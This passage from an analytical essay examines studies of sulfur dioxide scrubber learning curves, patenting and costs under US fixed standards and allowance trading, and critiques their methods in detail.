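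A survey of 111 scrubber installations in 1986–88, cited by Taylor, indicates how far reliability had improved. At 70 percent of them, the scrubber contributed 1 percent or less to the plant's total unavailability, a measure of how much of the time the plant could not run. This was true whether or not the plant had a bypass, a duct that lets the boiler keep running while the scrubber is out of service. The low figure therefore does not appear to result from plants bypassing scrubbers that had failed.

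The 1976 figures compared the scrubber's running hours with the boiler's. The survey used a different measure, so comparing the two doesn't show how large the improvement was. Some of the improvement also came from spending more on equipment rather than from learning. One expert called the wet scrubbers of the 1980s "gold plated" because they had costly alloys and spare equipment.

### The operating-cost curve

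Taylor also measured how running costs changed as plants gained experience. Her data cover 1985 to 1997 and come from a federal form on which power companies reported their scrubbers' costs each year. She found 88 plants that had scrubbers in service before 1986 and data for all thirteen years. She compared each plant's cost in a given year with the total electricity the plant had generated up to the year before.

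A single learning curve fitted to all 88 plants had an exponent b of 0.265. Each doubling of cumulative generation therefore cut cost by about 17 percent, since 2^(-0.265) is about 0.83. This learning rate is close to the 20 percent that researchers have found most often in manufacturing.

"Cost" here means the sum of two entries on the form, "labor and supervision" and "maintenance and all other costs." Taylor chose this sum after testing nine combinations of measures on 18 plants with limestone spray towers. The amount of limestone or electricity a scrubber used fell significantly with experience at only 17 to 38 percent of the plants, depending on the combination. Labor and maintenance costs together fell at 10 of the 18 plants (56 percent), the highest share for any of the nine combinations.

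The 17 percent figure therefore describes the part of operating cost that improved most clearly. Labor and maintenance make up about a third of the yearly expense in the EPA cost manual's example of a 500-megawatt plant, so a 17 percent saving on them would lower the total by only about 6 percent if everything else stayed the same.

The analysis corrected for inflation, with one index for wages and another for plant costs. It also compared each plant with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between plants, such as their size. But it did not adjust for changes in a plant's coal, the share of sulfur dioxide the plant removed, or how much it ran. A plant that ran for more hours in later years would have produced more electricity with the same crew, so its cost per kilowatt-hour would have fallen without any learning.

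The result also depends on when the count of experience begins. Taylor had data only from 1985, so she counted each plant's output from that year, although some of the scrubbers dated from the early 1970s. With steady output, a plant's counted experience would grow from one year's worth to twelve, or about 3.6 doublings, and at 17 percent per doubling its cost would fall by about half. But if the plant had already run its scrubber for ten years, its real experience would only have doubled, from eleven years to 22, and the same saving would be about 50 percent per doubling. The 83 percent figure is a fair summary of those thirteen years, but it can't be applied to a scrubber's whole life.

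Like other learning curves, this one cannot separate the effect of a crew's experience with its own scrubber from the effects of other changes in those years. Additives and instruments improved, and power companies cut staff in the 1990s as their industry became more competitive. Outside research also continued. For example, the utilities' research institute, EPRI, opened a center in New York State in 1987 to test scrubbers on high-sulfur coal.

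The dissertation is also unclear about how it calculated unit cost. It describes dividing each year's cost by cumulative output, which would produce a learning curve even without any learning, because cumulative output grows even when yearly cost is flat. But with that method, flat yearly costs would give a b of about 1, and most of the estimates are far lower, so Taylor probably divided by each year's own output instead.

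The results varied widely from plant to plant. When Taylor analyzed the plants one at a time, only 45 of the 88 showed a statistically significant fall in cost, even at a lenient 90 percent confidence level. Among those 45, b ranged from 0.13 to 1.48, with a median of 0.37, a saving of about 23 percent per doubling. A companion paper, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, calls the reductions in operating cost "significant and predictable." That may be true of a large group of plants, but nobody could have predicted the saving at a particular plant.

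Taylor and colleagues later described the same analysis differently. They wrote that the 88 plants had at least twelve years of operation and all used wet limestone scrubbers, and that experience was measured by the total electricity generation such scrubbers had treated nationwide. The analysis in the dissertation, which explains the method in much more detail, covered several types of scrubber and measured experience by each plant's own output.

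The data for the curve begin in 1985, after the worst operating problems were over. The curve therefore doesn't show how fast costs fell in the 1970s, when there was more to learn, or whether the 1979 standard sped up learning. Taylor suggests that records from 1974 to 1984 could help answer both questions.

### The SO2 Symposium

Operators could also learn from other companies' scrubbers, mainly at the SO2 Symposium, the conference that EPA had begun funding in 1973. It brought together power companies, vendors, government engineers and academics. EPRI became a co-sponsor in 1982.

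Ten of the twelve experts told Taylor that the conference had helped the technology develop. One recalled that thiosulfate spread to about thirty power companies within a year or two of discussions there. He also said that a European company acted on a materials problem within a week of hearing him describe it in a talk. Another expert thought the papers mattered much less than the contacts people made, because researchers shared more of their practical knowledge in person. Patents capture little of this exchange, since only two of the fourteen authors who wrote for at least half of the conferences held any of the sulfur dioxide patents in the dissertation's main dataset.

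Taylor used the conference papers to trace who worked with whom. She counted each pair of coauthors on a paper as one tie. She then sorted the authors by whether they worked for private firms, power companies, government agencies, universities, nonprofit research organizations or trade associations.

| Conferences | Average papers | Average authors | Ties between different types of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
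| 1973–77 | 41 | 78 | 19% |
| 1979–88 | 69 | 178 | 43% |
| 1990–95 | 108 | 297 | 44% |

The dissertation reports 39, 87 and 88 percent in the last column, but it counts each tie between different types twice, once for each side. The percentages here are calculated by counting each of these ties once, which agrees with the 20 percent that Taylor and colleagues later gave for the first period.

### Did the stricter standard bring researchers together?

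Taylor and colleagues infer from this pattern that the strictness of the 1979 standard strengthened collaboration. They add that the prospect of acid rain rules also contributed.

The timing fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The middle group of conferences begins in March 1979, three months before EPA issued the standard, and runs for almost ten years. Activity at the main conference roughly doubled between 1986 and 1988, when companies were installing fewer scrubbers but expected Congress to act on acid rain. In December 1985, the Department of Energy launched a $2.5 billion program in which government and industry shared the cost of demonstrating cleaner coal technologies. Joint projects of this kind would probably have led to jointly written papers regardless of the standard for new plants.

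New participants explain only part of the rise in coauthorship between people at different types of employer. Power companies set up EPRI, a nonprofit research organization, in 1973, and it began scrubber research a year later. At the 1973–77 conferences, nobody from a nonprofit research organization wrote a paper with an outsider. In the next period, these organizations were involved in more than a third of the coauthorship ties between different types of employer. Without them, the share of such ties would still have risen from about 20 to about 35 percent.

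Papers also gained more authors, and the share with a single author fell from 47 percent to 20 percent. A paper with six authors has fifteen ties between coauthors, compared with one for a paper with two, so a few large joint projects could have a big effect on the totals.

The end of the early lawsuits may also have helped. Power companies had little reason to write papers with EPA while they were fighting it in court over whether scrubbers worked. But the lawsuits do not explain why, in the 1970s, researchers from Bechtel and TVA mostly wrote with their own colleagues, since both organizations were running the Shawnee tests with EPA.

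The figures for the 1990s also count against the argument that stricter rules encouraged collaboration. The 1990 Amendments set a looser limit for existing plants and let them choose how to meet it, yet the share of ties between different types of employer barely changed. Working relationships may have outlasted the rule that encouraged them. Even for 1979, the data cannot separate the effect of a stricter rule from that of a bigger market, because the new standard raised the required removal rate and extended the scrubber requirement to many more plants at the same time.

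## The 1990s: allowance trading, fewer scrubbers and higher removal efficiency

In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to put the old coal plants, which the 1971 and 1979 standards had exempted, under a national cap on sulfur dioxide emissions. Under this system, called allowance trading, the government divides the cap into permits called allowances, and a plant needs one for each ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. Companies can buy allowances, sell any they don't need, or bank them for a later year. The law didn't require each of these plants to install scrubbers or meet a fixed emission rate.

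### Two phases of trading

Phase I started in 1995 and covered about 260 of the dirtiest generating units. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001) reports that each company received enough allowances for its units to emit 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, for a total of 8.7 million tons. That was only about 6 percent less than the 9.3 million tons the same plants had emitted in 1985. Phase II started in 2000, extended the program to most of the remaining coal plants, and capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level.

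According to Taylor and colleagues, the Phase II cap works out to 1.2 pounds per million Btu, the same as EPA's 1971 limit for new plants. But the Phase II figure was an average over about 2,500 units, and no single plant had to meet it.

Averaging emissions across plants greatly reduced the number of scrubbers companies needed. Suppose a company owns two identical plants burning coal that releases 4 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. If it puts a 95 percent scrubber on one of them, that plant emits 0.2 pounds and the average for the pair drops to 2.1, below the Phase I limit of 2.5. The other plant can keep running without a scrubber, and the company has allowances left to sell.

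Taylor and colleagues similarly write that companies usually switched many of their plants to coal with less sulfur and put high-removal wet scrubbers on a few others. Phase I of the trading program also subsidized scrubbers by giving extra allowances to companies that installed equipment removing at least 90 percent of a plant's sulfur dioxide.

### Cheap coal and cheap allowances

Even with that subsidy, vendors sold fewer scrubbers than they had expected when Congress passed the law. One reason was that railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from the West much cheaper to ship. Popp cites an estimate by Ellerman and colleagues that scrubbers accounted for 45 percent of the emission reductions in 1995, and switching to other fuels, such as low-sulfur coal, for the other 55 percent.

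Allowances were also cheaper than expected. Early forecasts put the price at $250 to $350 a ton in Phase I and over $500 in Phase II, but it soon fell to around $100, and sometimes lower.

The 500-megawatt plant in EPA's cost manual illustrates how this weakened the case for a scrubber. If the plant burns about 10,000 Btu of coal per kilowatt-hour, its coal would release about 60,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. A scrubber that removed 95 percent of this would save the plant 57,000 allowances a year, worth about $17 million at $300 each but only $5.7 million at $100. In 2016 dollars, which the manual uses, that is roughly $26 million and $9 million. The running costs in the manual's example are about $15.5 million. The allowances would therefore have covered the running costs and some of the capital cost at the forecast price of $300, but not even the running costs at $100.

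Companies that cut emissions cheaply before trading began built up a large bank of unused allowances. Berkeley Lab's summary of Taylor's 2012 paper *Innovation Under Cap-and-Trade Programs* describes the bank as a sign that prices would stay low for years. Power companies reconsidered their plans for cleaner technology and canceled many of them. The government could have tightened the cap, since cuts were cheaper than expected and new research pointed to greater harm to health, but the low price did not lead it to change the targets.

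Dry scrubbers did even worse than wet ones. During the 1980s, many people in the industry expected an acid rain law that would require moderate cuts at every old plant. EPA therefore shifted its research toward cheap equipment for such plants, including dry scrubbers and sorbent injection, which blows alkaline powder into the boiler or the exhaust. Under trading, however, low-sulfur coal was a cheaper way to make a small reduction, and a wet scrubber was a better choice for a large reduction at a single plant. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the 1990 Amendments eliminated the expected market for dry scrubbers.

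### The requirement for new plants did not end in 1990

Popp writes that the 1990 Amendments repealed the requirement to scrub 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide at coal plants. EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015), the agency's copy of the law, does list a section 403 headed "Repeal of percent reduction." But the plants had to follow EPA's regulation, which changed much more slowly.

The current regulation, eCFR's *Standards for sulfur dioxide (SO2)*, still applies the 90 and 70 percent requirements to units whose construction began on or before February 28, 2005. A company that started building a coal plant in 1995 therefore had to remove at least 70 percent of its sulfur dioxide, just as it would have in 1985, and from 2000 it also needed allowances for what it still emitted. When EPA revised the standard in 2006, it lowered the emission limit for new power plants and raised the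 maximum percentage reduction.

After 1990, new plants were therefore subject to both fixed standards and trading. Old plants had never been under a federal scrubber requirement, so trading did not replace one for them. This complicates treating 1990, as Popp does, as the year when one kind of regulation gave way to another.

### Popp's measure of scrubber knowledge

Popp started from the fact that patents on sulfur dioxide control, as a share of all successful US patent applications, had been falling since around 1980 and did not recover after 1990. This was puzzling because most economic models predicted that trading would encourage more invention than fixed standards would, since a plant that cuts emissions further always has more allowances to sell.

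Popp's explanation was that inventors' goals changed. A company required to remove 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide gains nothing by removing 95 percent, but it saves money if its scrubber becomes cheaper to run. Under allowance trading, it gains from both improvements. In the 500-megawatt example, going from 90 to 95 percent removal would save 3,000 allowances a year, worth $300,000 at $100 each. Popp therefore expected patents from before 1990 to lower costs without improving removal, and later patents to lower costs or improve removal.

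To test this, Popp used the federal form on which power companies report their scrubbers' costs and performance. Taylor used the same form for her operating-cost curve. The form listed 193 coal-burning units with scrubbers between 1985 and 1997. Popp kept 180 of them, dropping units with scrubbers he considered out of date because they removed 50 percent or less of the sulfur dioxide, and units whose recorded regulations took effect more than three years after the scrubber opened.

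He then counted all the US patents related to sulfur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997, using the patent office's own categories, and combined them into a "stock of knowledge" for each year. Patents take time to reach working plants, and eventually newer ideas replace them, so each patent's weight in the stock first rises and then falls. If P is the number of patents granted in a year and s is the number of years since then, the stock in year t is:

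K(t) = Σ e^(-0.1s) × [1 − e^(-0.25(s+1))] × P(t − s)

The sum runs over s = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first factor represents old patents becoming obsolete at about 10 percent a year, and the factor in brackets represents new ones spreading gradually through the industry. With these rates, a patent has a weight of 0.22 in the year it is granted, 0.48 at its peak four years later, and 0.13 after twenty years. Popp took the rates from earlier research on how long research spending takes to produce returns, and also tried many others.

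He built a second stock in the same way from patents granted in 1990 or later. If those patents worked differently from earlier ones, the second stock would reflect the difference.

The same rule can lead inventors to file patents and plants to buy better scrubbers, even if neither affects the other. Popp therefore replaced each year's actual patent stock with one predicted from which federal standards were in force, the price of low-sulfur coal, current and past allowance prices, and a time trend. For the stock of 1990s patents, he left out the federal standards.

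### Removal efficiency before and after 1990

The scrubbers' removal efficiencies differed a great deal with the rules that applied to the plant. In Popp's sample they break down as follows.

| Federal rule for the plant | Scrubbers | Below 90% | Exactly 90% | Between 90% and 95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 1971 standard | 80 | 44 | 23 | 7 | 6 |
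| 1979 standard | 41 | 16 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Neither standard, opened 1990–97 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 19 |

Only 17 percent of the scrubbers under the 1979 standard reached 95 percent removal, compared with 73 percent of those in the 1990s group. Nearly half of those under the 1979 standard were rated at exactly 90 percent, which strongly suggests that companies bought only what the rule required. Of the 16 rated below 90 percent, 14 were at plants with low enough emissions to qualify for the 70 percent minimum. Excluding those 14 raises the share reaching 95 percent to 26 percent, still far below the 1990s group.

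The average removal efficiency of new scrubbers rose through the 1970s, leveled off slightly below 90 percent under the 1979 standard, and rose again after 1990.

Popp then estimated how removal efficiency depended on the two knowledge stocks, controlling for the price of low-sulfur coal, the sulfur content of the plant's own coal and the rules it had to meet. Patents from before 1990 had almost no effect. A patent from the 1990s raised the removal efficiency of a new scrubber by about 0.024 percentage points after four years. With an average of 66 such patents a year, each year's patents added about 1.6 points. The difference between the two periods remained when Popp varied the rates at which patents spread and became obsolete.

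### What the 26 scrubbers can show

Neither new source standard covered the plants in the 1990s group, so these were mostly old plants that added a scrubber because of trading. The scrubbers under the 1979 standard were on new plants. Part of the difference between 17 and 73 percent could therefore come from the kind of plant rather than the rule.

The 33 plants begun before August 1971 are a fairer comparison, because they were also old and subject to neither standard but had their scrubbers before 1990. Only two of those scrubbers reached 95 percent, which supports Popp's view that something changed in the 1990s. But 11 of the 33 removed more than 90 percent, a larger share than among plants under the 1979 standard. Some owners evidently had reasons to exceed 90 percent long before they could sell allowances, and strict state limits may have been one reason.

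Before allowance trading began, new plants had also come under pressure to remove more than 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide. From 1987, EPA told companies seeking a permit for a major new plant to start from the most stringent control available and to justify anything weaker on technical or economic grounds. A vendor who could show that 95 percent removal was practical would then have had a good argument for every new customer.

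It is even harder to tell whether the improvement came from new inventions. Taylor and colleagues found that the best wet scrubbers already removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the gains in removal efficiency and capital cost came before the 1990 Amendments. Fifteen scrubbers in Popp's older groups also reached 95 percent. Plant owners in the 1990s may have bought scrubbers that vendors could already build, because each extra ton removed was now worth money. If so, trading did much more to get better scrubbers into use than to get them invented.

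Popp anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with much slower rates, so that a patent had its greatest effect 17 years after it was granted. Inventions from the patent peak of the late 1970s would then have mattered most in the mid-1990s. They still had almost no effect on removal efficiency, while patents from the 1990s did have an effect.

That check is weaker than it looks because the second stock starts from zero in 1990 and almost has to grow. Even if inventors had obtained exactly 66 patents every year, it would have risen almost linearly from about 15 in 1990 to about 220 in 1997. Replacing the actual stock with a prediction based partly on a time trend and allowance prices makes the problem worse. Anything else that raised removal during those years, such as growing use of older designs or a direct response to the allowance price, would look like an effect of new patents.

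The estimates also look much too precise. In the model, removal efficiency is 2.8 points lower for scrubbers under the 1979 standard than for the 1990s group, with an implied standard error of only about 0.15 points. But those groups contain 41 and 26 scrubbers, and efficiency in the larger one ranged from 70 percent to 95 percent or more. Popp notes that his standard errors leave out uncertainty about how fast patents spread and become obsolete.

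The evidence that owners chose higher removal in the 1990s is therefore much stronger than the evidence that patents from those years made it possible.

### Operating costs

Popp's second test used the same knowledge stocks to explain scrubbers' operating and maintenance costs, and here patents from before 1990 did have an effect. Four years after it was granted, an average pre-1990 patent lowered a scrubber's yearly cost by $4,077, and an average 1990s patent lowered it by $6,445, both in 1982 dollars. These savings are about 0.13 and 0.21 percent of the $3.05 million a year that the average scrubber cost to run.

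A saving this small can still be worth a lot across the industry. Popp valued the earlier patent's savings at $34,883 per scrubber over a 30-year life, or $6.07 million for all 174 units in this part of the study, using a discount rate of 7 percent. American companies across all industries spent an average of about $1.5 million on research for each patent they received, which only roughly indicates what a scrubber patent cost. He found similar results for capital cost, though the savings before 1990 were smaller and the data were less reliable.

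Popp's finding that 1990s patents saved more than earlier ones reversed when he assumed that old patents become obsolete more slowly. The finding that the earlier patents lowered costs is firmer and more relevant to whether a mandate can make a technology cheaper. It fits a simple explanation, that companies had to own scrubbers and vendors competed to make them cheaper to run.

The method misses some of the savings because it assumes each scrubber uses only the knowledge available in the year it opened. Many of the improvements of the 1980s, such as adding thiosulfate and organic acids, were made to scrubbers already running. Taylor's operating-cost curve followed the same plants over time, so it could capture these savings. The two studies measure different things and don't contradict each other.

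Popp cites two earlier studies with mixed results. A 1998 paper by Bellas found no significant sign of technological progress among scrubbers installed by 1992. A 2000 paper by Carlson and colleagues attributed to technology about 20 percent of the change in the cost of removing an additional ton between 1985 and 1995. Both studies used a time trend to represent technological progress, which Popp considered too crude because patenting had risen and fallen.

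Later work casts doubt on whether scrubber costs fell steadily in the 1990s. Economists have compared scrubbers from different periods using a hedonic model, which adjusts for differences in features by estimating how each feature affects price. Scrubbers installed under the 1990 Amendments were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but the savings seem to have come as a one-time drop, rather than the gradual decline with growing capacity that a learning curve would predict. One possible reason is that a plant with a broken scrubber could now cover the extra emissions with allowances, so its owner had less need to pay for spare modules.

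Scrubbers' electricity use fell by 30 to 45 percent where states opened their electricity markets to competition, but the switch to allowance trading had no such effect. Power companies that compete for customers have good reason to stop wasting electricity they could sell. Some of the savings of the 1990s therefore probably had little to do with sulfur dioxide rules, and a researcher whose model includes only patents and pollution policy could easily attribute them to new scrubber technology.

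### Patenting under cap-and-trade

Taylor's 2012 paper covered the sulfur dioxide market and a smaller one for nitrogen oxides in the northeastern and mid-Atlantic states. In both cases, according to Berkeley Lab, patenting peaked before the government adopted trading and, once the market was running, fell to levels not seen since national regulation of these pollutants began in 1970. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven’t stimulated innovation*, the decline affected technologies with a wide range of costs and technical characteristics.

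Taylor's explanation centers on the allowance price. Inventors and vendors mostly do not own allowances, but they can see from the price what cutting a ton of sulfur dioxide is worth to their customers. When the price was far below forecasts, they could expect to earn less from research that might take years to pay off.

The timing fits this account, but it also fits others. Patenting on sulfur dioxide control had been gradually declining since the late 1970s, and by 1990 the wet scrubber was a mature product with less left to invent. Vendors may also have prepared for a bigger market than they got, making the peaks before each program unusually high and exaggerating the later fall. The similar decline in the nitrogen oxides market is harder to attribute to the scrubber's age, but two programs are a small basis for generalizing.

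In *Adopt or Innovate*, Calel concludes from Taylor's paper that companies in past trading programs for sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and ozone-depleting substances cut emissions mainly with methods and equipment that were already available. This fits one reading of Popp's removal data, that plants adopted scrubbers that removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide and that vendors already knew how to build.

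### Fixed standards or trading

The argument that trading encourages invention is that a plant that can sell allowances gains from every ton it cuts, while a plant under a fixed limit has no further reason to improve once it meets the limit. Taylor and colleagues respond with the legal scholar David Driesen's argument that trading may, on balance, weaken the incentive to invent. Every allowance sold by a plant that cut more than it had to goes to a plant that will cut less, so the buyer's incentive shrinks as the seller's grows. In the example of the company with two plants, one buys a very good scrubber and the other buys nothing.

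But a uniform limit would not necessarily have done better. If both plants had to cut emissions from 4 pounds to 2.5, each could have burned or blended in coal with less sulfur, and the company might not have bought a scrubber. A lenient fixed limit, unlike the 1979 standard, would have left vendors with as few customers as a lenient cap did.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how strict the limits were. The Phase I average was about four times what a new plant burning typical eastern coal was allowed to emit. Grist's *Does cap and trade produce technological innovation*, a response to news coverage of Taylor's 2012 paper, attributes the weak targets to politicians who overestimated what the cuts would cost. Legal Planet likewise treats Taylor's paper as a warning against setting caps too high, not as proof that trading cannot work.

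Taylor and colleagues concede that supporters of trading can fairly object that scrubbers had already matured under fixed standards by 1990, which left little opportunity to see what trading could achieve. They still think the record under fixed standards would be hard for any trading program to beat. They recommend strict performance standards that leave the choice of technology open, with a review every five years or so to tighten them as the technology improves.

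Evidence from the European Union's carbon market suggests that trading can encourage some invention. By one estimate, the market raised low-carbon innovation by as much as 10 percent among the companies it covers, but had no measurable effect on patenting by other companies. If the same were true of sulfur dioxide, trading would have done little to encourage invention by the scrubber vendors, who had no emissions of their own to trade.

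## Studies of 1998 to 2005: how fast capital costs fell

Researchers disagreed widely about how much scrubbers' capital costs fell. The 11 percent learning rate comes from engineers' estimates for one standard scrubber, whose cost roughly halved between 1976 and 1995. Power plants' own records don't show the same fall, so how far to trust the rate depends on why they differ and how the researchers made the comparison.

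### What the plant records showed

Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, tested a prediction from economic theory that direct limits on emissions, the usual American form of regulation, give companies little incentive to improve their pollution controls. Bellas modeled scrubber costs using data on the design, performance and cost of scrubbers at US coal plants, and found no significant technological progress in those installed by 1992. This is the finding Popp cited.

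The cost of running an individual scrubber tended to fall over its lifetime, which agrees with Taylor's operating-cost curve. On this evidence, operators were getting better at using scrubbers, but new scrubbers were not measurably better than old ones.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that costs stayed the same. Companies installed fewer scrubbers in the later 1980s, so Bellas had less evidence from the years when new designs began to include many of the improvements in chemistry and reliability.

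Popp also cited *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) for technology's 20 percent share of the fall in the cost of removing an additional ton. The figure covers only generating units without a scrubber, which cut their emissions by burning cleaner coal. Over the decade before 1995, their cost of removing an additional ton fell by about $250, with almost $50 of that due to technical improvements and about $200 due to cheaper fuel. The improvements were better ways to burn low-sulfur coal in existing boilers and more efficient power generation.

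Only 17 percent of US generating units had scrubbers in 1995, and the law had required most of those. Carlson and colleagues assumed that these units would keep their scrubbers under any policy and added the same scrubbing cost to each scenario, so we can't learn from their results whether scrubbers became cheaper.

The studies show that the cost of cutting emissions with low-sulfur coal, which competed with scrubbers, fell by more than half in a decade, mostly because of fuel prices. Carlson and colleagues found that fitting more scrubbers to old plants would not have lowered the total cost of meeting the national cap.

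They also estimated what a mandate would have cost. They expected that by 2010 trading would save $784 million a year compared with a uniform emission limit, and almost $1.6 billion a year compared with forcing plants to install scrubbers, both in 1995 dollars. Forced scrubbing would therefore have cost about $800 million a year more than a uniform limit with the same total emissions. Any savings from learning would have to be weighed against that extra cost.

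### Pricing the same scrubber five times

Taylor took the data for the capital-cost curve from five engineering studies, which describe wet limestone scrubbers as they were in 1976, 1980, 1982, 1990 and 1995. Each study priced a complete scrubber for a standard plant, using the designs of the time. TVA produced studies of this kind in the 1970s and early 1980s, and EPRI began a similar series in the mid-1980s.

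The standard plant varied slightly between studies. One study, for example, assumed a smaller plant and coal with somewhat more sulfur. Taylor used a computer model of a power plant to adjust the estimates to the same 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulfur coal, then converted them all to 1997 dollars using an index of chemical plant construction costs.

Rubin and colleagues plotted these costs against the total capacity of scrubbers installed worldwide, because vendors and inventions crossed national borders. They used the capacity one year before each study appeared, to allow for the time between collecting data and presenting results.

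The first estimate, for 1976, was $254 per kilowatt, or $127 million for the whole plant. The learning curve that Rubin and colleagues fitted to the series accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the estimates (R² = 0.79). They attribute the savings mainly to better control of the chemistry, better construction materials, simpler absorbers and greater reliability.

Rubin and colleagues report that the capital cost estimates were checked against the actual costs of plants built at different times. Nobody could check estimates of running costs this way until a scrubber had operated for decades.

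They applied the same method to selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from a power plant's exhaust by passing it over a catalyst with ammonia. Power companies had little reason to buy this equipment without regulation either. Its capital cost was $105 per kilowatt in 1983 and fell by 12 percent with each doubling of capacity. The similar result is some evidence that the scrubber finding was not a fluke, though any weakness in the method would affect both numbers.

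The SCR estimates also show that costs can fall as engineers grow more confident. In the early 1980s, engineers worried that American coal, which has more sulfur than the coal burned in Japan and Germany, would cause trouble, so they specified conservative and expensive designs. Experience running the equipment later showed that they could safely leave things out, which saved money without any new invention.

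### Reconstructing the curve

Taylor also published an equation for a smooth curve through the five estimates, which makes it possible to reconstruct the costs approximately:

C = 0.0005x³ − 0.0767x² + 1.2978x + 249.07

Here C is the capital cost in 1997 dollars per kilowatt, and x is the scrubber capacity installed in the United States, in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). The equation gives these costs at successive doublings of capacity.

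| US scrubber capacity | Capital cost per kilowatt | Fall since the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | $255 | – |
| 20 gigawatts | $248 | 3% |
| 40 gigawatts | $210 | 15% |
| 80 gigawatts | $118 | 44% |

The last row is the least certain because the published coefficient of x³ has only one significant digit. The cost at 80 gigawatts could be anywhere from about $92 to $144, and the last drop in cost could be anywhere from 33 to 55 percent.

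Even so, the learning rate was far from constant. Cost barely moved at first, then fell faster with each doubling. Taylor notes that there was little reduction between 1976 and 1980, and that most of it came between 1980 and 1990. The 11 percent rate is an average over both periods. A learning curve fitted in 1980 would have shown scrubbers getting only slightly cheaper.

The average fall in the table is about 23 percent per doubling, or between 17 and 29 percent allowing for rounding. This is well above 11 percent, although both calculations use the same series of cost studies. They probably differ partly because they measure experience differently. Rubin and colleagues used worldwide capacity, which grew proportionally more than American capacity once Germany and other countries began installing scrubbers. Their one-year lag also gives them a smaller starting capacity. Both choices spread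 the same saving over more doublings, which lowers the rate. A learning rate depends on how experience is measured, so applying the 11 percent figure to growth within one country would be a mistake.

Taylor's equation fits the five estimates almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9992, but this is weak evidence that it describes how costs behave, because an equation with four adjustable constants will pass close to nearly any five points. Taylor's equation also can't be used for forecasting, because its curve turns upward at around 90 gigawatts and eventually reaches enormous costs. Taylor still suggested that equations like it could be useful in models of future technological change.

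The learning curve has only two constants and is safer to extrapolate, but five points don't determine it precisely. The exponent b is 0.168, and an R² of 0.79 from five points implies a standard error of about 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval for b runs from about 0.01 to 0.33, which corresponds to learning rates from about 1 to 20 percent. Even this range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the five estimates as independent, while the same two organizations produced all of them and probably reused many assumptions.

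### Why the plant records disagree

*Scaling and Cost Dynamics of Pollution Control Technologies* (Healey, 2013) helps explain why the two kinds of evidence differ. Healey objected that five standardized estimates were too few and might not reflect what happened at real plants, and instead used the installation costs that US power companies had reported to the federal government. More than 600 scrubbers had cost data, and 303 of them, installed between 1969 and 2010, had enough other information to include.

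Healey calculated learning rates from these records in several ways. The results depended heavily on the inflation index and on the measure of experience, which was either the number of scrubbers or their total capacity.

| Inflation index | Measure of experience | Other factors included | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (GDP) | Number of scrubbers | None | 4.1% |
| General (GDP) | Capacity | None | −1% |
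| Handy-Whitman | Number of scrubbers | None | 11.7% |
| Handy-Whitman | Capacity | None | 5.9% |
| General (GDP) | Number of scrubbers | Full model | 9% |
| General (GDP) | Capacity | Full model | −21% |

The Handy-Whitman index tracks the cost of utility construction, while the GDP index tracks prices across the whole economy. The choice of index affects the measured change in scrubber costs because construction costs can rise faster than other prices. For example, the chemical-plant index that Taylor used rose 54 percent between 1977 and 1982. Adjusted by that index, a scrubber whose price rose from $100 to $154 per kilowatt over those years would show no increase in cost. Adjusted by the GDP index, it would show an increase if general prices had risen by less than 54 percent.

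A construction index comes closer to isolating improvements in the technology, because it removes changes in the price of steel and labor. A general index is better for judging how much of a burden the scrubber was to its buyer. Some of the disagreement about whether scrubbers became cheaper therefore comes from different definitions of "cheaper".

The full model included eleven other factors, such as the size of the scrubber, the sulfur content of the coal and whether the scrubber was a retrofit. In most versions of the model, experience had no statistically significant effect. Healey concluded that there was effectively no learning in capital costs, and that costs might even have risen with experience.

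The data are too noisy to support such a strong conclusion. Among scrubbers installed between 1980 and 1998, reported costs ranged from $67 to about $2.5 million per megawatt, in 1982 dollars. The lower figure, about 7 cents per kilowatt, is almost certainly an error. Even with the highest and lowest tenths excluded, costs ranged from $26 to $287 per kilowatt. The full model explained only about 10 percent of this variation, and a much larger version explained about 30 percent. Healey suggests that the rest probably came from conditions at individual sites, such as an awkwardly placed boiler or a shortage of local welders.

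It was also hard to separate the effect of experience in the model from other things that changed over time. Energy prices and cumulative capacity had a correlation of 0.91, which alone makes the standard error on experience about 2.4 times as large as it would be if the two were unrelated. With an error that large, an 11 percent learning rate could easily go undetected. With experience measured by the number of scrubbers, the full model's estimate was 9 percent. That estimate was not significantly different from zero, but it is close to the rate Rubin and colleagues found.

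Adding more factors to a model can also hide learning. As scrubbers became more reliable, buyers needed fewer spare modules, which lowered the capital cost. Healey's model held the number of modules per megawatt constant, so its estimate of the effect of experience left out this saving. Taylor thought the fall in capital cost included most of the gain in reliability.

The standardized estimates, by contrast, leave out cramped sites, labor shortages and badly managed projects, so they show how the design improved rather than what the average buyer paid. If buyers increasingly installed scrubbers at difficult old plants, the average price could rise while the price of the standard scrubber fell.

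Some of the remaining disagreement arises because some studies measure progress by time and others by deployment. A time trend like the one Bellas used assumes that cost changes steadily from year to year. But reported costs, which Healey adjusted for general inflation, rose quickly until about 1973, dipped, peaked around 1982, fell considerably until about 1994 and then rose again. A straight line fitted to costs that rise and then fall can be nearly flat. According to Healey, a 2005 regression study of scrubber costs also found a slight upward time trend in capital cost that was not significant.

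A learning curve can miss such turns too, because it allows cost to move in only one direction as capacity grows. The five design studies mostly avoided this problem because they began in 1976. Both sources show that costs fell during the 1980s, which is the best evidence that the fall was real.

### The years before 1976

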